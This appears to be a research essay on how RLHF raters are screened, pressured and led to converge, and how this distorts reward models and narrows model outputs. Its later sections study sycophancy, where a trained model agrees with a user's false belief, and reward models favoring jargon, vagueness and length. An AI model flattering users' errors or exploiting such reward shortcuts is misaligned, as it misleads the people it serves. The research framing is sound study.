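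Developers can drop some conflicting labels and keep others. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removed only labels that contradicted the stated preference. If two raters both thought the first answer was good but one called the second "normal" and the other called it "bad", it kept both labels.

Repeating items, discussed earlier as a basis for raters' pay, could also serve as a filter. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filter produces better reward models. But if one rater calls a request harmful both times and another calls it fine both times, their disagreement is probably real, and the filter would keep it.

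## Raters who work on Gemini and ChatGPT

Companies that make chatbots publish little about how they check their raters. OpenAI and Anthropic described their methods in some detail in 2022. For 2025 and 2026, most of the evidence comes from raters who spoke to reporters or to a union, and the companies' statements are only a few sentences long.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

OpenAI tested people before letting them label InstructGPT's training data. The researchers flagged sensitive content in a set of texts, ranked a set of model outputs, and compared each candidate's answers with their own. They used about 75% agreement on both tasks as a soft cutoff. They also scored answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts, and made the final choice by judgment.

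A test like this can produce agreement without anyone guessing, because it keeps people whose taste already resembles the researchers'. Suppose half the candidates like short answers, as the researchers do, and honestly agree with them 80% of the time. The other half like long answers and agree 65% of the time. On a test of 50 comparisons, about 81% of the first half would reach 75% agreement, but only 7% of the second. Lovers of short answers would then make up 92% of the team. (A candidate who wants the job can also guess what the researchers like, of course.)

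OpenAI's figures don't show that the screening test made labelers agree more with one another. Labelers who passed it agreed 73% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors who hadn't taken it agreed 77% of the time. The untested group produced no training data, so the two groups may have compared different outputs, and the difference doesn't establish that screening reduced agreement. But screening seems a poor explanation for why OpenAI reported more agreement than the 63% in Anthropic's data, since OpenAI's unscreened labelers also exceeded that rate.

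The instructions are a more likely reason. OpenAI's researchers wrote them and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and Coyne quotes the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. At first, labelers also had to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guesswork about how an unknown customer would use it. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content.

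For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic let its crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter the rest by agreement. According to Coyne, the researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But they also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks made the workers' judgments less independent, though perhaps unavoidably.

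In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined how much latitude raters had in Anthropic's data and another safety dataset. In their example, a tired user asks a chatbot for health advice. Raters may prefer different replies depending on whether they care most about accuracy, sending people to a doctor or calming the user. The researchers concluded that raters had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily, choosing against the principles the researchers were checking. That seems a little harsh, since Anthropic had invited its raters to use their own judgment. But this latitude also creates close calls, where an incentive to match other raters has the most effect.

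### When two Gemini raters disagree

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, supplies raters to Google for Gemini and other products. It had about 1,400 raters in May 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Many are "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate and earn at least $20 an hour.

In September 2025, the *Guardian* published interviews with ten GlobalLogic raters. They said that several people rated the same case and that those whose ratings didn't match went to a "consensus meeting". One rater said that in practice the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers".

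This is the most direct public evidence that a rating company's procedures can replace a rater's own assessment with someone else's, but it is one sentence from one rater. The rater described people changing answers they had already given, so their first answers may have been honest. Raters would be guessing if they began to anticipate the meetings and gave the expected answer from the start.

Raters would have a reason to guess each other's answers even if nobody paid them for matching, because meetings over disagreements take time. Suppose a rating takes five minutes, a meeting takes ten, and honest raters disagree on 27% of cases, as OpenAI's labelers did. Meetings would then add an average of 2.7 minutes per case, increasing the time by more than half. A rater who can predict her partner's answer can avoid most of that extra time, as well as being bullied.

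How the meetings affect the final ratings depends on whose answer prevails when raters disagree. Suppose Ann is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, Ben is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Then both are right on 56% of the questions, both are wrong on 6%, and they disagree on the other 38%.

| How they settle disagreements | Final answers that are right | Recorded agreement |
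|---|---|---|
| Whoever is right persuades the other | 94% | 100% |
| Ben always gets his way | 80% | 100% |
| They toss a coin | 75% | 100% |
| Ann always gets her way | 70% | 100% |

If Ann always wins, the final answers are her first answers, and the company has paid Ben for nothing. The meetings are worthwhile if raters change their answers for good reasons. The company can't tell which is happening from the final ratings alone. It would have to keep the first ratings and check how often the rater who was right gave way, using questions whose answers it knows. Nobody has published an audit comparing Gemini ratings before and after discussion, so we don't know which row of the table is closest to the truth.

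Meetings also erase information about how opinion is divided, because a second rater whose answer has to match the first adds nothing to the range of opinion recorded. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* argues that a developer who wants only the majority's verdict does best to add more items, but one who wants the range of opinion needs more raters for each item.

A year earlier, in The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, half a dozen GlobalLogic workers had described a more hierarchical way of settling disputes in their work on Gemini. When colleagues disagreed over how to word a reply to a loaded question, such as why an aging population in Asia is a bad thing, other people made the final decision. Allison Harbin, who has a doctorate in English, complained that these people were not ethicists.

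A worker in that position has more reason to learn what the decider prefers than what her colleagues prefer. That does little harm if Google wants its own policy applied, but it wastes the independent judgment of people with doctorates. Coyne warns that companies can present ratings as independent judgments while steering the raters toward the company's view, which makes the raters appear partly responsible for what the model does.

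### Time limits, unclear standards and a 97% target

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by AWU-CWA and TechEquity in September 2025, provides the widest evidence on raters' working conditions. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour.

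Only 14% of those surveyed said their employer had made it completely clear how to remain in good standing. Half found the standards somewhat unclear, and 36% found them very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker lost access to the platform for three months and never learned why.

Unclear standards could make raters either more or less likely to guess what others will say. A rater who doesn't know that her employer measures agreement can't aim for it. But a rater who knows only that something is being measured may decide that it is safest not to stand out. One contractor on Google projects described this kind of worry about speed, wondering whether they were leading or "in the middle of the pack". The survey did not ask whether people felt the same about their answers. Another worker said that people lost their jobs "randomly" whether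 they worked well or badly. If raters generally believe that, they have little reason to match each other's answers.

Time pressure can make raters' answers converge even when no one is guessing what others will say. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet an average time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and a former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Two rushed raters may agree because both relied on length, layout and the opening lines. A company could test this by giving a random half of its raters more time and comparing how often raters agree within each half.

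Raters also work outside their fields. Google used to instruct Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in something like coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters learned that they should no longer skip such prompts. They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise in the subject. Google replied, correctly, that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. But if a chemist and a novice must reach the same rating on a chemistry answer, style and format are the only parts they can both judge. The notes could help if Google used them to give the chemist's rating more weight.

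Reviewers don't always give weight to a rater's expertise. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described losing marks when a reviewer with no business expertise disagreed. Managers sometimes advised workers to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead of appealing. A worker who takes that advice learns to give reviewers what they will accept. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of the people who commission data work, describes a similar problem in hiring, where improvised qualification tests can disregard workers' existing expertise.

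The pressure to match would be strongest if GlobalLogic meant its accuracy target literally. Fraizer reports that content moderators there had to be 97% accurate, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters of AI responses faced the same target, with guidance that didn't cover many of the responses they saw. Neither account explains what GlobalLogic counted as accurate. If it meant agreeing with a reviewer who had judged the item independently, honest raters could rarely reach 97%. When opinion splits 60–40, two people agree only 52% of the time. For them to agree 97% of the time, about 98.5% of careful people must favor the same answer. That is plausible for spotting a banned image but not for choosing between two decent poems, where a rater would have to learn the reviewer's taste. If the reviewer instead sees the rater's answer first and objects only to plain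 mistakes, honest raters may reach 97% easily.

GlobalLogic also limited what its workers could say to one another. In early 2025, it banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey on pay and conditions. Content moderators could no longer ask each other too many questions. Fraizer presents this as an effort to hold back the union, and it had no obvious connection to keeping answers independent. A moderator who can't ask what her colleagues chose is less able to copy them or learn from their reasons, but she still has to meet the target.

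These accounts consistently describe hurry, vague instructions and insecure jobs. But several involve the same employer and the union that was organizing its workers, so they are not fully independent. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. They also included search raters and content moderators, not just people who rate chatbots. Raters who found their meetings friendly and their instructions clear had less reason to contact a reporter. The accounts are therefore good evidence that these conditions exist, but they don't show how common they are. Only the remark about bullying describes raters giving up their own answers and deferring to colleagues.

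### What Google does with the ratings

Google replied to the 2024 report that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems are working. It gave the *Guardian* a similar answer about its models in 2025. If those answers are complete, a rating that someone changed to reach agreement in a consensus meeting did not train Gemini in the way that a contractor's ranking trained InstructGPT.

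Her answer could still matter, because a company that measures its systems presumably uses the results to decide which version to release or what to fix. Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, but one writes longer replies and raters expect each other to favor length. The version with longer replies will win the comparison, and the company may keep it, even though no ratings entered the training data.

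The word "directly" also leaves room for indirect effects. Google Search has about 16,000 contract raters, and *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes their scores as data for both testing and training its rankings. No single score moves a page up or down, but together the scores can affect rankings. Search and Gemini are different products, so this doesn't show that Google trains Gemini on ratings. But Gemini's raters do more than rate. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, told Fraizer that he often rewrote the AI's responses or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products.

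### OpenAI's contractors and the AI tools they aren't supposed to use

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The article draws on internal documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several possible responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

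It makes sense that contractors must state how they interpret the prompt before they rate anything, because a reviewer can then see whether two people disagree about the responses or only about what the prompt means. The standard for rating is vaguer. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and a contractor who finds most chatbots too gushing must decide whether "appropriately" refers to her own taste or to OpenAI's.

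A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work. Of three contractors who spoke to Cox anonymously, one thought that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it catches.

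If many contractors ask the same AI model which response is better, their answers will converge even though none of them has thought about the others. Suppose honest raters split evenly between two responses, and a popular AI tool always picks the first. If 30% of raters submit the tool's answer, the first response gets 65% of the votes, 30% from those raters and 35% from everyone else. Two random raters now agree 54.5% of the time instead of 50%, a rise that a manager could easily miss. The effect on the majority vote is much larger, with a panel of three favoring the first response 72% of the time instead of 50%.

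This resembles raters copying one another, except that they draw on a common source and never see each other's answers. Hiding earlier ratings or removing a bonus for matching wouldn't prevent it. A company could look for it by giving the same comparisons to the most popular AI models and checking whether some raters agree with a model's choices, including its odd ones, far more often than their colleagues do. Such a rater might just share the model's taste, so the company would also need to see how she rates without access to the model.

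Cox's report doesn't show that AI tools chose the ratings. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and the first two relate to how someone wrote a critique. A contractor may pick a response honestly and then ask a chatbot to explain the choice in better English. That would make the critiques sound alike but leave the ratings independent.

The reviewers may also influence one another. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern and not to tell a contractor what made them suspicious. But contractors often post examples in Slack and ask "Is this AI?", and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. People probably post only work that already looks suspicious, so most of those answers could be right. Still, a reviewer who reads three replies of "yes" before giving a verdict is in the same position as the later participants in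 the herding experiments.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, given the hundreds of other people rating. If companies stopped checking agreement between raters altogether, they would lose an easy way to catch such people.

Companies can screen out bad raters without a demanding standard. If a company required raters to agree with a colleague on at least 60 of 100 shared comparisons, someone who answered at random would pass about 3% of the time, and someone who picked the worse response each time would almost never pass. A rater who typically agrees with colleagues 73% of the time, like OpenAI's labelers, would hardly ever fail, so she would have no need to adjust her answers. A careful rater with more unusual taste, who agrees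 65% of the time, would fail about one time in eight, which is a good reason to look at her work before dismissing her.

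## What convergent ratings do to a reward model

A reward model's training data show which response each rater chose, but not why. If raters copy a colleague, consult the same chatbot or report what they expect others to say, they change the share of labels favoring each response, which the reward model learns from.

### From a share of labels to a reward gap

Most developers train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If responses A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

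$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the gap settles at the log-odds of those choices:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of labels that favor A. An even split gives a gap of zero.

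Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. If they all report their own judgment, the reward gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. Now suppose half the raters instead report what they think the majority will say, and they correctly guess A. The other half still split 60–40, so A gets 50% + 30% = 80% of the labels. The gap more than triples, to ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, even though the raters' own preferences haven't changed.

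The next step is to train the policy, the model that writes the outputs. Developers usually combine the reward with a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the model it started as. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With honest labels, the trained model's odds of writing A are 2.25 to 1, so it writes A 69% of the time. With the guessers' labels, the odds are 16 to 1, so it writes A 94% of the time and B only 6%, although 40% of people prefer B.

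The size of this effect depends on the penalty. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model would reproduce the label shares, writing A 60% of the time with honest raters and 80% with guessers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would write A 98% of the time even if every rater were honest, so guessing could reduce B only slightly further. Guessing therefore matters most to a developer who wants to keep some variety. It can also change which response the model usually gives. If the starting model wrote A 20% of the time and $\beta$ were 0.5, honest labels would raise this to 36%, while the guessers' labels would raise it to 80%.

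So far the guessers have been right about the majority. Suppose instead that they wrongly expect most people to choose B. Players made a similar choice in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, where they wrote red to match a partner even though blue was the most common free choice. A then gets votes only from the raters in the honest half who prefer it, or 30% of the labels. The gap becomes −0.85, and the trained model writes A 16% of the time, even though most people prefer it.

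Even a minority of guessers can flip the sign of the reward difference between A and B. If 60% of people prefer A and a share $g$ of raters report B regardless of their own view, A gets $0.6(1-g)$ of the labels, which falls below half once $g$ passes one sixth. If 90% of people prefer A, the share needed to reverse the result rises to about 44%. Raters are most tempted to guess on close calls, which are also the easiest to reverse.

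### What happens when developers combine the labels

Suppose a developer has many pairs like this one. Some ways of combining the labels make both the honest preference and the guess look stronger:

| What the developer trains on | Labels for A, all honest | Labels for A, half guess | Trained model writes A, all honest | Trained model writes A, half guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's label per pair, or every label separately | 60% | 80% | 69% | 94% |
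| The majority of three raters | 65% | 90% | 77% | 99% |
| Two raters, dropping pairs on which they split | 69% | 94% | 84% | Over 99% |
| Three raters, keeping only unanimous pairs | 77% | 98% | 92% | Over 99% |

Collecting a single label per pair preserves the proportion of raters who prefer each response, on average, because the reward model can pool labels from similar pairs. Majority voting helps when the question has a right answer, but it exaggerates the majority's preference when the question is a matter of taste. Dropping pairs on which raters disagree exaggerates that preference further. Guessing hides some of the disagreement, so fewer pairs are dropped. With two raters per pair, the developer keeps 52% of the pairs if everyone reports their own judgment and 68% if half of the raters guess what others will say.

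A developer may also let raters call two responses equal. If 30 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 see no difference, dropping the ties gives a 60% preference for A and a reward gap of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 55% and a gap of 0.20.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared some of these choices on real ratings. In MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs, after the researchers set aside those with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, the figure was 24% after the researchers restored the high-disagreement samples left out of the public release. Most of the disagreements in a sample they examined came from unclear requests or differences in taste, especially about response length, and fewer involved errors.

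The researchers then trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every label separately. On pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the first model gave its favored response an average 79% chance of winning, and the second gave 67%. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. These averages can't fall below 50%, because they are always for the response the model favors, but training on majority labels clearly raised the probabilities even for pairs that people found equal.

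### Why more raters don't help

Hiring more raters reduces only the part of the error that varies from rater to rater. In the example with 80% of labels for A, a sample of 100 labels would typically miss that figure by about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about 0.4. The larger sample would still not correct the 20-point gap between 80% and the honest share of 60%.

When raters guess wrongly what the majority prefers, a larger panel is more likely to choose the less popular response. If most people prefer response A but it gets only 30% of the labels, a panel of three chooses A 22% of the time and a panel of nine only 10% of the time.

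Raters can make the same errors without guessing what others will say. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make AI models write more or less assertively. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a subset. The crowd workers missed factual errors, more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer. Each output had about four ratings, and adding raters who had the same trust in a confident tone would not have corrected the mistake.

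The outputs' assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with separate ratings of their overall quality. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't measure how much tone alone affected the ratings. But a reward model trained on such ratings can fit them better by scoring confident answers higher, including wrong ones.

### A taste for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that a shared taste can narrow what AI models write. The researchers were trying to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give nearly the same answer repeatedly. When asked five times for a joke about cars, one model replied each time that the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road.

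They proposed that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable text over equally good but less expected text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. The researchers measured how typical a response was by how probable it was according to a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

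They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to see whether the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating:

$$P(\text{1 rated more helpful than 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\ell_1 - \ell_2)}}$$

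Here $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). If typicality made no difference, $\alpha$ would be zero. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far too large to be plausibly due to chance. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean in relative typicality to one above would raise a response's chance of winning by 17–19 points, from about 41% to 59%.

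The researchers also checked four other datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because these comparisons didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of the datasets.

Even the HelpSteer result doesn't fully separate familiarity from quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable.

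### From familiar text to fewer kinds of answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues then worked out what such a bias would do in training. They assumed that the reward is a response's true usefulness plus $\alpha$ times its log-probability according to the base model. Putting that reward into the formula for the ideal policy makes each response's probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

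When several responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model produces four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the trained model produces them 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% of the time. With an exponent of 5, the first joke appears 79% of the time and the last almost never appears. Without the bias, the exponent would be 1 and the proportions would stay the same as in the base model.

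The measured bias can't go into this formula as it is, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the exponent applies to the probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that results from using 0.57 directly. The bias would still favor typical text, but alone it might explain only a modest part of the collapse, especially in long responses.

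The researchers' own measurements also point to other causes. They scored how varied the poems from Tulu, an open family of models, were at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO roughly halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which used no comparisons.

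Other models lose variety at different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an analysis in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also describes how researchers traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, which explains the habit without reference to raters' taste. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) says collapse is not inevitable, since some models produce more varied outputs than the human data they are supposed to match. But it also says that a reward model that learns raters' preferences perfectly will learn their typicality bias too, and that collecting more preferences won't remove it.

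### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt, not the ratings. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, but the most typical list of five has some variety.

In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. With it, the Tulu model kept about 67% of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% when the researchers asked for one poem at a time. The method takes more computing time per request, and weaker models sometimes wrote worse answers with it.

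Much of the gain may come from asking for a list. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 for single requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities, and human judges saw little difference between the two kinds of list. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which mainly compares models on questions with many valid answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

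*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests why lists help. When the researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of separate requests produced the same option, although the models could describe an even distribution. They attribute this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, a different explanation from raters' taste. A better prompt can work under either explanation, so its success does little to show which one is right.

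### Liking familiar text is not guessing

A rater with a typicality bias may honestly prefer the more familiar of two jokes. A rater who is guessing what others will say may prefer the less familiar one but still choose the familiar one because she expects her colleagues to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured which responses won, so both raters' choices would push $\alpha$ in the same direction.

The two motives could easily reinforce each other, because a familiar answer is also a natural focal point. To separate them, a company could pay a random half of its raters for matching and the rest a flat rate, and run the same regression on each group. If $\alpha$ were higher among the raters paid for matching, the difference would be the effect of guessing. The weight in the flat-rate group would come from taste, or from real differences in quality that the correctness ratings missed.

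The remedy depends on whether raters are guessing what others will say or reporting their own taste. Removing a bonus for matching other raters would stop the guessing, but it wouldn't change the ratings of people who honestly like familiar jokes. A developer who wants more variety than raters like has to overrule them, or at least stop treating a mild preference as a reason to give everyone the same joke.

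### Does the trained model acquire the taste too?

If preference training makes a model write predictably, it might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing by others. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two open families of fairly small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each family's base model and the versions saved after each stage of training wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

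Training did make the writing more predictable. The trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7–9% less surprising per token than those of their base model, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24–25% less surprising, as measured in each case by a base model from the other family. Almost all of this change happened during supervised fine-tuning.

When the question was which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, according to the best estimates. The data are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. A story's length and its position on the page did gain influence in several cases.

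The trained models also became unreliable at judging creativity. When the researchers scrambled the words of a story and asked one Zephyr model which version was more creative, it picked the scrambled one 87% of the time. When they asked which was better, it picked the original 88% of the time.

This evidence comes from two families of models acting as judges, with only ten story prompts, and doesn't test a reward model trained on human ratings. A reward model learns directly from raters' choices, so it could absorb their typicality bias even if these judges did not.

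In a follow-up experiment more relevant to the HelpSteer result, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good. When they made the model choose less likely words, its stories contradicted themselves. In one, a river was on the map and then missing from it. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Some of what looks like a bias toward typical text may therefore be a reasonable dislike of text that doesn't make sense.

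### Lists, length and jargon

Length and layout, which raters can use to give matching ratings without reading closely, can also sway a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined how much reward models rely on five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the preferences of four reward models.

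Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than half the pairs. The exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The models' strong preference for lists, however, was close to people's.

To find out where the models learned this, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data, a collection called Skywork. Responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time. These figures are not a clean measure of what human raters like, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe Skywork's labels as a mix of human and AI judgments.

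Even a weak preference for jargon, such as 54.4%, can cause much harm when nothing else separates two responses. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. If a reward model adds 0.18 to the score of any response with jargon, the jargon version of an otherwise identical pair gets the higher score every time. Training then pushes the policy toward jargon wherever jargon doesn't lower the score in some other way. The same arithmetic would apply to a small bonus for length that came from raters guessing what their colleagues would choose.

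To correct this, the researchers added training pairs that contradict the shortcut. They took a response that raters had rejected, rewrote it to include more of a feature such as jargon, and trained the reward model to prefer the response raters had chosen. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a general test. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by a few points for lists and flattery, because the models had not been favoring these more than people did, and the new pairs made the models favor them less than people did.

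A developer who suspects that raters are guessing what others will say might penalize length. This will help if raters chose long responses because they expected others to, but if they liked the detail, the penalty removes something they wanted.

### When raters favor agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic when it goes along with a mistake in a user's question instead of correcting it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when ratings will make this more common.

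One analysis uses pairs in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the average is positive and the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model will score agreeing responses higher on average, and mild optimization will make the policy more sycophantic. Strong optimization is harder to predict, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

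Because the average uses log-odds, it can differ from a simple count of votes. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. The strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the narrow majorities in the other nine and brings the average to −0.11, so the reward favors correction.

This makes the result sensitive to guessing on the pairs where raters feel most strongly. Suppose a fifth of the raters on the tenth pair choose the agreeing response because they expect their colleagues to. Support for it rises from 5% to 24%, and a large majority still choose the correction. But the average over all ten pairs becomes +0.07, so the reward now favors agreement.

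To see how common such a tilt is in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

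They then tested whether the tilt predicted behavior, using best-of-N, which generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that optimization amplifies whichever tendency the reward contains. It also means that a reward model that favors corrections makes the policy more truthful.

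The experiment doesn't show why raters favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find an agreeing response more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are the cause, sycophancy should be worse when people rate responses to their own questions, as they do in some datasets. The researchers have not tested this. A third possibility is that raters expect other raters to reward a friendly tone. Having separate people write the questions and rate the answers would help with shared mistakes, but not with the other two causes.

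They also derive a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right amount keeps the policy from becoming more sycophantic than the starting model while otherwise changing it as little as possible. In practice, developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

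### Training on the spread of ratings

A developer who wants the reward model to reflect disagreement can train it on the share of raters who chose each response. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls these shares soft labels, as opposed to the hard labels that come from a majority vote, and notes that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can represent disagreement about two responses only by moving their scores closer together. It scores two responses equally both when everyone finds them equally good and when people are evenly split between them with strong preferences.

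One alternative is to give each response a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which shows how much opinions of it vary. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra judgments per response are enough to fix them: whether it clears a low bar, and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low bar and 50% put it above the high bar, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is also 1. If 98% put it above the low bar, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is only about 0.5.

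The method produced better reward models on four datasets with divided ratings, and using those reward models for training or for selecting outputs also gave better results. But the datasets had no extra judgments from people, so the researchers used judgments from other reward models and AI judges instead. The measured spread may therefore partly reflect those models' tendencies.

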